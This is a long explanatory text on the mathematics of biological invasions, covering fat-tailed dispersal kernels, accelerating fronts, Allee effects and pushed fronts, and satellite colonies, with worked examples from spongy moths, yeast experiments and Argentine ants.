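The diffusion model assumes a Gaussian kernel, so it cannot account for rare long jumps, such as those of seeds carried by jays. Integrodifference equations, such as the growth-and-kernel equation that Haubrock and colleagues use, can use any kernel. Kot, Lewis and van den Driessche (1996) showed in *Dispersal Data and the Spread of Invading Organisms* how to calculate the speed of an invasion from such a model.

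As in the diffusion model, suppose the density at the sparse leading edge falls off as exp(−sx) and the whole profile moves forward by c in each generation. At any fixed place near the edge, this movement multiplies the density by exp(sc). The newcomers at that place come from parents at various distances u behind it, where the density is exp(su) times as high. Averaging this factor over the kernel gives

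M(s) = ∫ k(u) · exp(su) du

which mathematicians call the kernel's moment-generating function. Reproduction multiplies the density by R as well, so exp(sc) = R · M(s). A population that starts within a bounded area again advances at the lowest speed this allows:

c = min over s of ln[R · M(s)] / s

For a Gaussian kernel with variance σ², M(s) is exp(σ²s²/2) and the minimum is σ√(2 ln R), the familiar 2√(rD).

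The formula gives long moves far more weight than the calculation of D does. If R is 10 and σ is 1 kilometre, the minimum lies at s = 2.1 per kilometre, and a forward move of 5 kilometres counts over 40,000 times as much as staying put. In the calculation of D, the same move counts only 25 times as much as a move of 1 kilometre.

A kernel that falls off more slowly than every exponential is called fat-tailed. For such a kernel, exp(su) grows faster than k(u) shrinks, so the most distant parents contribute the most and M(s) is infinite for every positive s. The formula no longer gives a speed, and Kot and colleagues showed that the front in this model keeps accelerating.

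### Two kernels with the same variance

Suppose two populations each have an R of 10 and move along a line with a variance of 1 km² per generation. The first has a Gaussian kernel, and the second has a kernel proportional to exp(−3.31√x), where x is the distance in kilometres. Half of the individuals in the second population move less than about 260 metres, compared with 670 metres in the first. But about 1 in 200 moves more than 5 kilometres, compared with about 1 in 1.7 million in the first.

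For the fat-tailed kernel, Kot and colleagues found that the density far from the start is roughly the number of descendants, R^t, multiplied by the kernel itself. The front is where this product falls to the detection density. To leading order, 3.31√x equals t · ln R, so

x = (t · ln R / 3.31)²

| Generations | Gaussian kernel (km) | Fat-tailed kernel (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 12 |
| 10 | 21 | 48 |
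| 20 | 43 | 194 |
| 40 | 86 | 774 |

Doubling the time doubles the distance under the Gaussian kernel and quadruples it under the other kernel. The leading-order formula leaves out the number of founders and the detection density, which matter less as time passes. For one founder and a detection density of one individual per kilometre, the fuller formula gives 53 kilometres after 10 generations and 202 after 20. Observations from only the first five generations would give little reason to prefer one kernel to the other.

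Some kernels have even fatter tails. The Cauchy distribution, for example, falls off with the square of distance and has infinite variance. In the same model, when R is 10, a front with this kernel more than triples its distance from the start every generation.

### Five forecasts from the same fruit flies

Kot and colleagues also tried the method on real data, the distances at which Dobzhansky and Wright had recaptured genetically marked fruit flies. These distances, published in 1943, reached 0.38 kilometres from the release point. Another researcher had fitted eight curves to the recapture counts, but three imply an infinite number of flies and so cannot serve as kernels. Kot and colleagues put each of the other five into an integrodifference equation with R = 10 and ran it for 12 generations.

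The Gaussian fitted the counts worst, and its front advanced less than 1 kilometre in total. A kernel that falls exponentially on both sides fitted well and gave a constant speed of about 0.15 kilometres per generation. The best fit was a fat-tailed curve of the same type as the example above. After 12 generations, its front was about 15 kilometres from the start and still accelerating. It gained about 2.6 kilometres in the last generation, nearly seven times the longest distance in the data.

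The ranking of the kernels by front speed can also depend on R. Two of the five kernels have a maximum dispersal distance, and their fronts cannot advance farther than that in one generation. These fronts are faster than the exponential kernel's at low R but slower at high R.

Kot and colleagues warned against relying on the fat-tailed forecast. Every organism has a limit to how far it can travel, and cutting off the tail at that limit restores a constant speed, though possibly a very high one. They also called it perilous to extrapolate far beyond the observed distances. More data of the same kind may not settle which curve is right. In an analysis they cite of 325 data sets on plant disease dispersal, exponential curves and power laws (which have fat tails) generally fitted about equally well, although power laws did better for fungi with very small airborne spores.

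Fungi such as wheat stem rust can travel very long distances. In 1923 the rust spread north through North America at about 54 kilometres per day. In 1925 it appeared almost simultaneously across 970 kilometres, perhaps after a single shower of spores.

### How rare the long jumps have to be

Hallatschek and Fisher (2014), in *The acceleration of evolutionary spread by long-range dispersal*, worked out which kinds of tail lead to which kinds of growth. They studied a favourable gene, as R. A. Fisher had in 1937, but the results also apply to invaders. In their simulations, each site on a grid is either empty or full. Full sites send out jumps at random, and a jump that lands on an empty site fills it. The rate of jumps to any particular place at distance r falls as 1/r^(d+μ), where d is the number of dimensions. The rate of all jumps longer than r therefore falls as 1/r^μ, so long jumps are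 rarer when μ is larger. If μ is 3, jumps of more than 100 kilometres are a thousand times rarer than jumps of more than 10.

On a plane, where d is 2, they found the following long-term behaviour.

| Exponent μ | Growth of the occupied radius |
|---|---|
| Above 3 | Constant speed |
| Between 2 and 3 | A power of time, t^(1/(μ−2)) |
| Between 0 and 2 | Stretched exponential, exp(B·t^η), with η = log₂[4/(2+μ)] |
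| Approaching 0 | Exponential, as in a fully mixed population |

If μ is 2.5, the radius grows with the square of time. A stretched exponential grows faster than any power of time but more slowly than a true exponential. When μ is 1, η is about 0.42. As μ approaches 0, η approaches 1 and distance stops mattering, because a jump across the whole habitat is almost as common as a short one. In d dimensions, the boundaries lie at μ = d + 1 and μ = d.

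Hallatschek and Fisher explain these results by asking how a place at distance ℓ(T) comes to be occupied at time T. A long jump must have founded a colony near it early enough for the colony to grow and reach it. A jump at an early time has few places to start from. A late jump has to land very close to the target, because the colony has little time left to grow. Jumps made about halfway, at T/2, therefore contribute the most. The number of possible starting points is then proportional to ℓ(T/2)^d, and so is the number of suitable landing points. For the place to be occupied at about time T, one such jump has to be likely:

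T · ℓ(T/2)^(2d) / ℓ(T)^(d+μ) ≈ constant

If ℓ grows as t^β, the powers of T cancel when 1 + 2dβ = (d + μ)β, so β = 1/(μ − d), the exponent of the power law in the table.

In the power-law range on a plane, where μ is between 2 and 3, the variance of the jumps is finite, so D exists and one can calculate a constant front speed of 2√(rD). But the front accelerates, so measuring D does not give its actual speed.

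In the power-law range, the radius depends on the product of time and the rate of successful long jumps, so halving that rate doubles the time to reach a given radius. Slower local growth delays the start of the acceleration but, to leading order, doesn't affect how the radius grows afterward.

Real invasions may never reach these long-term laws. At first, short moves dominate and the radius grows at a constant speed. Long jumps take over later, and near μ = d the transition is extremely slow. For μ = 1.8 on a plane, the time until the stretched exponential appears is more than a million times the time until long jumps become important, and the population would have covered the earth long before then. A curve fitted to a few decades of records therefore cannot identify the long-term law.

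The calculation also assumes that a lone arrival can found a colony. With a strong Allee effect, where sparse populations shrink, long jumps fail and do not accelerate the front (*Evolution arrests invasions of cooperative populations*, 2015). Another assumption is that the rate of jumps depends only on distance. Hallatschek and Fisher found that the same regimes can hold on a network of random links if many different links connect distant regions. If most traffic runs through a few hubs, the outcome depends on the particular network.

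### Whole individuals cannot travel in fractions

For power-law jumps, Hallatschek and Fisher predict much slower spread than deterministic models, which give exponential growth for every positive μ. The difference arises because Hallatschek and Fisher count only whole individuals. Clark, Lewis and Horvath (2001), in *Invasion by Extremes*, raised the same objection to the accelerating fronts in Kot's model, noting that a parent produces a finite number of seeds and the furthest lands at a finite distance.

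The fat-tailed example above shows how the error arises. A single founder leaves ten offspring, and the expected number that land more than 20 kilometres ahead of it is about 0.00003. In reality, an offspring lands that far ahead in about one invasion in 34,000. The deterministic model places 0.00003 of an individual there in every invasion, where it multiplies tenfold per generation. After nine more generations, this fraction has about 30,000 descendants if crowding does not limit them.

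The objection does not hold for every kernel. Jacobs (2015), in *Long-range dispersal, stochasticity and the broken accelerating wave of advance*, simulated populations on a line and varied how strongly chance affected them. Chance usually stopped the acceleration for fat-tailed kernels, but the acceleration persisted for some power laws that fall off more slowly than 1/r³. This matches Hallatschek and Fisher's boundary for a line, where constant speed requires μ above 2, meaning that the jump rate falls faster than 1/r³. The kernel in the example falls faster than any power of distance, so its front should eventually settle at a constant speed.

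How long the front accelerates first depends on how dense the population can become. If crowding limits it to 1,000 dispersing individuals per kilometre, an average of only one individual per generation lands more than about 8 kilometres ahead of the front, so the front cannot keep gaining much more than that each generation. The deterministic formula predicts a larger gain from the ninth generation, and its error grows after that. With a million individuals per kilometre, the corresponding distance is 27 kilometres, and the formula does not predict a larger gain until the 29th generation. Deterministic acceleration may therefore describe the early spread of an abundant insect or fungus fairly well, but it is a poor description for large, scattered animals. Jacobs likewise found that, for long-range kernels, simulations approach the deterministic result only slowly as chance matters less.

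For trees, Clark and colleagues calculated how far the furthest of a parent's seeds travels on average and assumed that the next advance starts from there. This is a lower limit, because trees further back also send out seeds. Their kernel for red maple has a fat tail and an infinite variance, yet the result is a steady 40 metres per year on average, in irregular leaps. Gaussian and exponential kernels fitted to the same data give 10 and 20. If the front starts as a continuous stand, the rate can at first approach 100 metres per year. The formula for the lower limit is

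c = √(πuR/2) / T

where u measures the width of the kernel and T is the generation time. Speed rises with the square root of R, whereas in the Gaussian case it rises only with the square root of ln R. Seed production therefore matters much more than it did in Skellam's calculation.

This estimate still assumes that every seed that lands far ahead grows up and produces the average number of offspring. Clark and colleagues assumed that only about one seed in a thousand survives to reproduce, which is within the range found in modern forests, so the furthest seed usually leaves no offspring. This assumption lowered the predicted speeds about a hundredfold, to metres per century for poorly dispersed species. They suggested that trees may have spread more slowly after the ice age than earlier models had predicted.

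At Glacier Bay in Alaska, however, Sitka spruce has advanced by 300 to 400 metres per year onto land exposed by retreating glaciers. Clark and colleagues compared this with their formula, using seed data from a related spruce and a generation time of 50 years. With middle values for the other inputs, the formula gives about 240 metres per year, though they had to guess R within a factor of ten. This version ignores early deaths. Reducing the speed by two orders of magnitude to account for them would leave only a few metres per year, which looks much too low for open ground, where seedlings probably face less competition.

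## Allee effects and the difference between pulled and pushed fronts

The models so far mostly assume that a lone arrival breeds at least as well as an individual in a crowd, which is untrue of many species. A female spongy moth in North America can't fly and lives only a few days as an adult. If no male finds her by her scent in that time, she leaves no offspring. Females go unmated more often when moths are scarce, so growth per head falls as the population gets sparser. Ecologists call this an Allee effect, after the American ecologist W. C. Allee.

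Predators can also cause an Allee effect. The mice in a wood may eat most of ten moth pupae but only a small share of ten thousand. Allee effects can also arise in animals that defend themselves as a group, or that find or digest food better together.

An Allee effect is strong if sparse populations shrink and weak if they only grow more slowly. A strong effect creates a threshold density, below which a population dies out unless newcomers keep arriving.

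A strong Allee effect changes which individuals drive the front. With logistic growth, the few individuals at the outer edge multiply fastest and pull the front forward. With the Allee effect, those individuals would die out if left alone. The front advances only because emigrants keep arriving from the denser population behind it, so ecologists call it a pushed front.

### A front that slows, stops and retreats

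The standard model of a strong Allee effect replaces the logistic growth term with a cubic one:

∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x² + r u (1 − u)(u − a)

Here u is the density and a is the threshold, both as fractions of carrying capacity. In this equation r only sets the overall pace of growth and decline. The growth rate of a very sparse population is −ra, which is negative.

One can find the speed by guessing the shape of the front. Suppose that the density falls at a rate of k·u(1 − u) per kilometre, which gives an S-shaped curve that is steepest at half density. Putting this into the equation for a front that moves at speed c, and dividing by u(1 − u), gives

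ck = Dk²(1 − 2u) + r(u − a)

This has to hold at every density, so the terms containing u must cancel, which requires k = √(r/2D). The remaining terms give the speed:

c = √(rD/2) · (1 − 2a)

With r = 2 per year and D = 25 km² per year, √(rD/2) is 5 kilometres per year.

| Threshold a | Growth per head when very sparse (per year) | Highest growth per head (per year) | Speed (km per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
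| 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.41 | 4 |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.13 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1.2 | 0.08 | −1 |

Movement only redistributes individuals, so the front advances only if births exceed deaths across the front as a whole. When a is 0.5, the losses in the sparse half cancel the gains in the dense half. When a is 0.6, the front retreats, although the same population would persist if it filled its habitat. Individuals leave its edge for empty ground and die there faster than births can replace them. More movement makes such a population retreat faster.

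### The smallest colony that can grow

Lewis and Kareiva (1993), in *Allee dynamics and the spread of invading organisms*, showed that a new colony whose density is above the Allee threshold can still fail if it occupies too small an area. The colony grows in its dense core but loses individuals that disperse past its edge. A small colony has a long edge relative to its core, so it loses individuals faster than it replaces them.

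The cubic model gives a rough size for this critical area. The front of a circular colony of radius R advances at about c − D/R, where c is the speed of a straight front, so the colony shrinks if R is less than D/c. With the values in the table, the critical radius is about 6 kilometres when a is 0.1 and 25 kilometres when a is 0.4. These figures apply to a colony at full density, and a sparser one must be larger to expand. The 6-kilometre figure is only a crude estimate, because the colony's edge zone is nearly as wide as the colony itself. If the threshold a is 0.5 or more, no colony surrounded by empty ground can expand, however large.

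A colony just above the critical size grows very slowly at first. When a is 0.4, one with a radius of 30 kilometres advances at about 0.2 kilometres per year, and one with a radius of 100 kilometres at about 0.75. On a map this looks like an accelerating invasion, although the speed eventually levels off. Veit and Lewis explained the house finch's early acceleration this way in 1996. Lewis, in *Finding the sweet spot for invasion theory*, cites that work as a rare comparison of an Allee model with a real invasion. Acceleration alone is weak evidence of an Allee effect, since improving survey effort could produce the same pattern.

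Vercken, Kramer and colleagues (2011), in *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth*, used spongy moth trapping data from 12 pairs of consecutive years to look for a critical area. They defined a colony as a group of adjoining traps that had all caught males and were surrounded by empty traps, and counted it as persisting if any of its traps caught a moth the next year. The analysis included an average of 1,235 colonies per pair of years. Larger colonies were more likely to persist in all 12 comparisons, and denser colonies were more likely to persist in 10, after allowing for area. The area at which a colony had an even chance of persisting was mostly between 1 and 100 square kilometres, and it was larger far from the established range.

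Small colonies might also die out by chance. Vercken and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. They assume that a mated female has 150 daughters, of which 2% survive. With an average of three surviving daughters each, even three females have less than a 0.0002 chance of rapid extinction. But the calculation treats each death as independent, and a late frost could kill a whole small colony at once. Some of the smallest apparent colonies may also have been stray males with no females nearby. The pattern fits a critical area well, but the size of that area is very uncertain, since plausible changes in the inputs to their model alter it by a factor of about 10,000.

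### How patchy habitat can pin a front

On uniform ground, the front in the cubic model stands still only if a is exactly 0.5. In patchy habitat, a front can get stuck over a wide range of conditions, which ecologists call pinning. According to *Pinned, locked, pushed, and pulled traveling waves in structured environments* (Wang, Matin and colleagues, 2018), pinning requires a fragmented habitat, a strong Allee effect, and movement so limited that the next patch never reaches the threshold.

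One of their growth models makes this easy to calculate. Suppose a species lives in a row of woods, and each year 10% of the population of every wood moves to each neighbouring wood. If the density in a wood is then at or above the threshold, the wood fills to capacity. If it is below, half the animals die. An empty wood next to a full one receives 10% of its capacity in the first year, and 5% remains after the deaths. After the next year's movement it holds 14%, and after the following year's almost 16%. If it never fills, its density after movement levels off at about 17%.

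With a threshold of 20%, the wood never fills and the front is pinned. With a threshold of 15%, it fills in the third year, and the front then advances by one wood every three years. Raising the share that moves to each neighbour from 10% to 10.5% does not change this speed. Wang and colleagues call such fronts locked. They found locking in all three growth models they tried, as long as the Allee effect was large enough. Locking also persisted in their simulations with considerable random variation.

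A modest reduction in movement may therefore not slow an invasion at all, while a slightly larger one may stop the front entirely.

### Pushed fronts without a threshold

A front can also be pushed if sparse populations grow, provided that denser ones grow sufficiently faster. *Neither pulled nor pushed* (2017) measures this with a cooperation parameter B. Growth per head is r(1 − u)(1 + Bu), where r is once again the growth rate of a sparse population. If B is 1 or less, there is no Allee effect. Between 1 and 2 there is a weak one, but the front is still pulled and moves at 2√(rD). If B is above 2, the front is pushed and its speed is

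c = √(rD) · [√(B/2) + √(2/B)]

This is the earlier speed formula with −1/B in place of a and rB in place of r. For the mammal in the earlier example, if B is 8, growth per head peaks at 44% of carrying capacity, where it is about 2.5 times the sparse rate. The front then advances at 12.5 kilometres per year instead of 10. The weak Allee effect therefore makes the front faster than growth at the sparse rate alone would, but slower than if the species grew at the peak rate even when sparse.

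Carrying capacity now affects the speed, because cooperation usually depends on the number of neighbours rather than on how full the habitat is. Suppose B equals the carrying capacity, in animals per square kilometre, divided by 10. The invasion then spreads at 10 kilometres per year when the carrying capacity is 10 or 20, at 12.5 when it is 80, and at 16.7 when it is 180.

Under a strong Allee effect, carrying capacity can determine whether the front moves. If the threshold is 40 animals per square kilometre, then a, the threshold divided by carrying capacity, is 0.1 where the land supports 400 animals per square kilometre and 0.5 where it supports 80. Thinning out the population behind the edge should therefore slow a pushed front, although it does not slow a pulled one. Making the habitat poorer should also slow a pushed front.

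### Experiments with yeast and wasps

Lewis points out that field tests of invasion speed have mostly explained past invasions, which nobody can repeat. Laboratory experiments with yeast can be repeated, and they can test predictions made in advance. In *Range expansions transition from pulled to pushed waves*, Gandhi, Yurtsev and colleagues (2016) grew budding yeast in rows of small wells and moved a little liquid between neighbouring wells to imitate dispersal. They controlled the Allee effect by choosing which sugar the yeast grew on. Yeast takes up glucose and galactose directly, but it breaks down sucrose outside the cell, and much of the product drifts away to neighbouring cells. A lone cell therefore grows poorly on sucrose, while a dense population grows well.

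The yeast fronts were pulled on glucose and galactose, and their speeds closely agreed with a version of Fisher's and Skellam's theory adapted to the wells. The fronts were pushed on sucrose and had a steeper edge, as theory predicts. Galactose supports more yeast than glucose but slower growth, so comparing the two sugars also tested whether carrying capacity affects a pulled front, and Lewis reports that it did not. These results are strong evidence that the mechanism works, though the experimenters chose how the yeast dispersed and did not allow rare long moves.

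In *When higher carrying capacities lead to faster propagation* (2021), Haond, Morel-Journel and colleagues combined equations, simulations of individuals and laboratory populations of *Trichogramma chilonis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in moth eggs. They compared a basic Fisher–KPP case with cases that added either a strong Allee effect or greater dispersal under crowding. With either addition, fronts moved faster where the carrying capacity was higher. Chance in small populations had the same effect, so a link between carrying capacity and speed is not enough to show an Allee effect. The researchers suspect that the link is more common than ecologists had expected.

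### The spongy moth's uneven advance

The spongy moth is the best field case. Tobin, Whitmire and colleagues (2007), in *Invasion speed is affected by geographical variation*, used trap catches from 1996 to 2004 to estimate its Allee threshold in three regions. They divided the area near the front into cells of 5 by 5 kilometres and defined the threshold as the lowest catch that was matched or exceeded in the same cell the next year half the time. It was 2.2 moths per trap in Wisconsin and 20.7 in West Virginia, Virginia and North Carolina. In Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, populations declined more than half the time even at high densities, so there was no threshold to estimate.

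The moth also spread more slowly in years when the Allee effect was stronger. The correlation was −0.74 in Wisconsin, −0.88 in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, and −0.95 in the southern region. Each figure is based on at most eight pairs of years, and the spread rate and the strength of the Allee effect both come from the same trap data. A good year for moths at every density would raise the replacement rate of sparse populations and also move the front forward, producing a correlation even without an Allee effect. Poor habitat may explain much of the result in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois, where the moth's preferred trees are less common.

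Tobin and colleagues could not explain why the threshold varies. Predation by small mammals and the relation between male numbers and mating success seem similar across regions. Vercken and colleagues suggest differences in how far males disperse as an explanation.

The thresholds are low compared with the moth's carrying capacity, which is estimated at 283 moths per trap in Wisconsin and 673 in the southern region, so a is about 0.01 and 0.03 respectively. In the cubic model, these values would slow a continuous front by about 2% and 6%. Traps do not measure high densities well, but these figures suggest that the Allee effect slows this moth mainly by killing off small colonies ahead of the front.

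Such losses can also make the advance uneven. Johnson, Liebhold and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2006 that the moth's range grows in pulses, separated by periods when the border hardly moves. They explained the pulses by a strong Allee effect combined with occasional long jumps. While the population near the border is sparse, too few moths leave it for new colonies to survive. Once it is dense enough, many colonies pass the threshold at about the same time and the range jumps forward. The population at the new border is sparse, so the advance stalls again. The woods in the example above fill in pulses for a similar reason.

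### Recognising a pushed front in the field

The most direct evidence of whether a front is pulled or pushed is how the population grows at low density. If sparse populations shrink, any front that advances by local movement must be pushed. If they grow slowly, a modeller also needs to know how much faster dense populations grow, because weak Allee effects can leave the front pulled. Lewis notes that these data are hard to get because they require observations of small, declining populations. Small counts also mislead, because a trap that catches one stray male this year will often catch none the next, which looks like a decline in the population.

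A front that moves faster than 2√(rD) could be pushed, but unrecorded long moves would also make it this fast. The shape of the front is another clue, because in the model with B = 8, density at the outer edge falls twice as steeply with distance as in a pulled front with the same r and D. Detecting this difference in the field requires reliable counts at very low densities.

Genetic samples may help distinguish pulled from pushed fronts where nobody counted the population during the invasion. In a pulled front, the few individuals at the tip are the ancestors of most of the later population, so genetic diversity falls. Pushed fronts keep more diversity because many individuals from behind the tip also contribute. In later yeast experiments, populations on galactose lost diversity as fast as if they had been about 10,000 times smaller. Populations on sucrose kept far more, and those on glucose,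 which the experimenters now classed as weakly pushed, were in between. In a real invasion, repeated introductions from abroad could also keep diversity high, so this evidence is hard to interpret without knowing their history.

### Long jumps under an Allee effect

Haubrock and colleagues note that Allee effects can reduce the acceleration that a fat-tailed dispersal kernel would otherwise cause. Whether they prevent it entirely depends on what happens to a lone arrival.

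With the fat-tailed kernel from the earlier example, and a population at carrying capacity everywhere behind the front, arrivals in one generation reach about 5% of carrying capacity 1.4 kilometres ahead of the front, but only about 0.3% at 5 kilometres. These percentages hardly change as the range grows, because crowding limits the population behind the front. If the Allee threshold is 5%, the arrivals at 5 kilometres die out, and the front cannot keep advancing farther each generation than it did in the last. A strong Allee effect therefore prevents acceleration when individuals travel separately.

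In Kot's model, an invasion with a weak Allee effect still accelerates if sparse populations increase from one generation to the next. The acceleration starts later because the distant arrivals multiply more slowly.

Even a strong Allee effect may fail to stop long jumps if the travellers arrive together. By Vercken and colleagues' figures, one spongy moth egg mass carried on a car or a load of firewood would produce about three adult females, with males close by. These females have a much better chance of finding mates than the same number scattered over a county. Species that reproduce without mating avoid this cause of an Allee effect, so even one traveller may be enough to start a population.

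## Satellite colonies ahead of the front

A camper van can carry spongy moth eggs far beyond the front. If the moths that hatch find mates, they start a satellite colony, an isolated population surrounded by uninvaded land. The colony then spreads outward as the original introduction did. Ecologists call this mixture of short-range movement and occasional long jumps stratified dispersal.

Sharov's lecture notes *Stratified Dispersal* (1999) break the process into three steps: a jump founds a colony, the colony grows, and it merges with other colonies and with the main range. More founders then disperse from the larger range. Sharov also divides the area near the front into an infested zone where colonies have merged, a transition zone of isolated colonies, and an uninfested zone beyond them. Trap catches from Virginia and West Virginia in 1995 clearly show the moth's isolated colonies.

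### Counting colonies instead of individuals

Shigesada, Kawasaki and Takeda (1995), in *Modeling Stratified Diffusion in Biological Invasions*, wanted to explain why many ranges grow slowly at first and faster later. Their model tracks n(z, t), the number of colonies with radius z in year t. Local spread enlarges every colony's radius at a constant speed c, which comes from Skellam's model:

∂n/∂t + c ∂n/∂z = 0

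If c is 1 kilometre per year, the colonies with a radius of 5 kilometres this year are those that had a radius of 4 last year. New colonies enter at radius zero:

c · n(0, t) = ∫ F(z) · n(z, t) dz

F(z) is the number of successful colonies that a colony of radius z founds each year. It is constant if, for example, all founders leave from a single harbour in each colony. It rises with the radius if founders leave from the edge, and with the area if they leave from all over the colony.

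The model has two versions. In the scattered version, founders travel so far that colonies never meet. In the coalescing version, founders land a fixed distance beyond the edge of the main range, and the range absorbs each colony when the two touch.

### Growth before colonies overlap

Suppose every occupied square kilometre founds λ colonies a year. A colony of age a covers πc²a², so it founds πλc²a² colonies a year. If the founding rate grows exponentially at a rate g, it was lower by a factor of exp(−ga) when the colonies now aged a began. Adding up what colonies of all ages contribute to the present founding rate gives

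πλc² ∫ a² exp(−ga) da = 1

The integral is 2/g³, so

g = (2πλc²)^(1/3)

Total area eventually grows at the same rate. With c = 1 kilometre per year and λ = 0.001, g is about 0.18 per year and the area doubles every 3.8 years. The averages for an invasion that starts from a single colony are as follows.

| Years | Satellites founded | Area of first colony (km²) | Total area (km²) | Radius of a circle with the total area (km) |
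|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 314 | 348 | 11 |
| 20 | 12 | 1,257 | 2,475 | 28 |
| 30 | 84 | 2,827 | 15,600 | 70 |

For the first decade the invasion looks like ordinary diffusion, and in about a third of such invasions no satellite would exist by year ten. By year 30, satellites hold more than four fifths of the area, although no colony's edge has moved faster than 1 kilometre per year.

Because g depends on the cube root of λ, an eightfold cut in λ only halves the growth rate, lengthening the doubling time to 7.5 years. The total area after 30 years would be a quarter as large. An Allee effect that kills seven out of eight new colonies has the same effect, since λ includes only colonies that survive. Slower local spread has a stronger effect, as dividing c by 2.8 halves g.

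Once growth is exponential, half of all colonies are less than 3.8 years old, but these colonies cover only about 3% of the area.

The calculation assumes that a new colony expands at full speed from the start. Liebhold and Tobin (2006), in *Growth of newly established alien populations*, compared growth models with historical data on spongy moths and found a delay before expansion in both. The real populations also behaved in ways the models had not predicted, perhaps because of Allee effects and chance. In the example, a five-year delay before each colony expands lengthens the doubling time from 3.8 to 4.8 years.

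### When colonies merge

The scattered version gives exponential growth whatever the founding rate. Growth can't stay exponential, because more and more jumps land on occupied ground. The coalescing version allows for this, and its results depend much more on the founding rate.

*The coalescing colony model* (2017) writes the growth of the main range as the sum of local growth along its edge and the area of the satellites it absorbs. Suppose founders land a distance L beyond the edge, with q of them per kilometre of edge per year. The main range advances at speed v while the satellite grows towards it at speed c, so they meet after L/(v + c) years. The satellite's radius is then x = cL/(v + c), and

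v = c + πq·x²

With c = 1 kilometre per year, L = 20 kilometres and one founder per 100 kilometres of edge per year, the range eventually advances at 2.2 kilometres per year. It absorbs satellites when they reach a radius of about 6 kilometres. Doubling the number of founders raises the speed to only 2.8 kilometres per year, while doubling the length of their jumps raises it to 3.5 kilometres per year.

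Shigesada and colleagues sorted well-documented invasions by whether the range grew linearly, in two phases or at an accelerating rate. The version of the model in which colonies merge can produce all three patterns.

- With a constant founding rate, the satellites add less and less compared with the growing edge. The long-term speed is c and the curve is a straight line, as in Skellam's plot for the muskrat.
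- If founding rises with the radius, the range advances at c until the first satellites merge with it, after L/2c years (ten in the example). It then settles at a higher constant speed, which gives a two-phase curve.
- If founding rises with the area, each kilometre of edge receives more founders as the range grows, so the front keeps accelerating. In the long run the radius grows as t^1.5.

*Modeling the spatial growth of cities* (2025) applies the same model to towns. Its simulations matched the theory well when the founding rate was roughly proportional to the radius, but less well when it rose much more steeply.

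Continued acceleration is the most doubtful of the three results, because founders from deep inside a large range must travel far to reach empty ground. Miltz (2015), in *Analysis and extension of the coalescing colony model of invasive species spread*, let founders start away from the edge and travel varying distances. In every case he tried, the invasion was slower than the original model predicted and approached a constant speed. If jump length is limited, only founders from a strip along the edge can reach empty ground, and the area of that strip grows with the radius of the range.

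The coalescing model also keeps the main range circular, although a range that has just absorbed a satellite must bulge on that side. This matters because irregular fronts can move faster. Kawasaki, Takasu and colleagues (2006), in *How does stochasticity in colonization accelerate the speed of invasion*, simulated a grid in which each empty cell fills at random, at a rate proportional to how many of its eight neighbours are occupied. The front moved 2.18 times as fast as a straight front that fills cells on a fixed schedule, because rows that got ahead by chance also colonised neighbouring rows. Long jumps made the difference larger.

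### The spongy moth since 1900

The spongy moth reached North America in 1868 or 1869, when an amateur naturalist brought it to the Boston area. Liebhold, in *Gypsy Moth Spread in North America*, gives these average rates of spread:

| Period | Rate (km per year) |
|---|---|
| 1900–1915 | 9.5 |
| 1916–1965 | 2.8 |
| 1966–1989 | 20.9 |

Liebhold and two colleagues published these rates in 1992. They also put measurements of population growth and the drift of young caterpillars into Skellam's model, which predicted a spread of about 2.5 kilometres per year. This is close to the rate in the middle period but only about an eighth of the rate in the last. Since females can't fly, the natural explanation is that people carried the moth. Liebhold describes how accidental transport founds isolated populations just ahead of the front, and how these populations then merge. The moth's range in Michigan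 and parts of Ontario began with a separate accidental introduction to Michigan in the early 1960s, which eradication attempts failed to remove.

Spread that was fast, then slow, then fast again fits none of the three standard curves. The Shigesada model holds c and the founding rule constant, but traffic and control efforts changed a great deal during the century. The rates are good evidence that local diffusion alone could not have driven the recent spread, but they do not show which version of the colony model is right.

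People may not have carried all the founders of satellite colonies. Tobin and Blackburn (2008), in *Long-Distance Dispersal of the Gypsy Moth*, concluded that long jumps were important early in the invasion of Wisconsin and suggested that weather might have helped. They thought the jumps had since become less important because the part of the state most exposed to arrivals from other sources was already heavily infested.

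### Argentine ants

The gap between local and long-distance movement is even wider in the Argentine ant, *Linepithema humile*. Its colonies spread by budding, in which queens and workers leave a nest on foot and start another nearby. The queens do not make mating flights. Suarez, Holway and Case (2001), in *Patterns of spread in biological invasions dominated by long-distance jump dispersal*, reconstructed the invasion at three spatial scales from published reports, museum records and their own surveys. Budding colonies spread by at most about 150 metres a year on average, while the annual jumps averaged about a thousand times as far.

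The ants reached New Orleans around 1891. At 150 metres a year, they would have spread only about 16 kilometres by 2000, but by then people had carried them to six continents and many oceanic islands. Suarez and colleagues found that human transport was also the main way the ants spread across the United States.

The slow local spread still matters because it enlarges the area from which people can pick up ants. Under the scattered model, with c = 0.15 kilometres per year, the infested area doubles every decade if one successful new colony a year comes from every 425 square kilometres of infested land. The actual number of new colonies probably depends more on trade and traffic than on area.

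Budding is easier to see within a small region. On two Californian islands, separate infestations range from less than 500 square metres to more than 427 hectares and expand roughly in circles. On one island, they advance 10 to 57 metres a year. Even at the fastest rate, a circular infestation would take about 20 years to reach 427 hectares. Colony sizes can therefore roughly indicate when jumps happened, provided that colonies grow at similar speeds and have not yet merged.

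*Undesirable dispersal via a river pathway of a single Argentine ant supercolony* reports that the ants spread 70 to 180 metres a year over ground in Japan, but that fragments of colonies can also raft down rivers. A satellite colony downstream may therefore have arrived without people carrying it there.

### Stratified dispersal and fat tails

Stratified dispersal can occur without a fat-tailed kernel. Suppose 99% of individuals move locally, with a standard deviation of 1 kilometre along a line, and the other 1% make jumps with a standard deviation of 30 kilometres. If both groups have Gaussian kernels, the combined kernel is not fat-tailed. With ten offspring per individual, the formula of Kot and colleagues gives a constant long-term speed of 29 kilometres per generation, compared with 2.1 without the jumps. The front accelerates only until it reaches that speed. Making jumps ten times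 rarer reduces the speed only to 23 kilometres per generation, although the formula allows fractions of individuals and so exaggerates the effect of very rare jumps.

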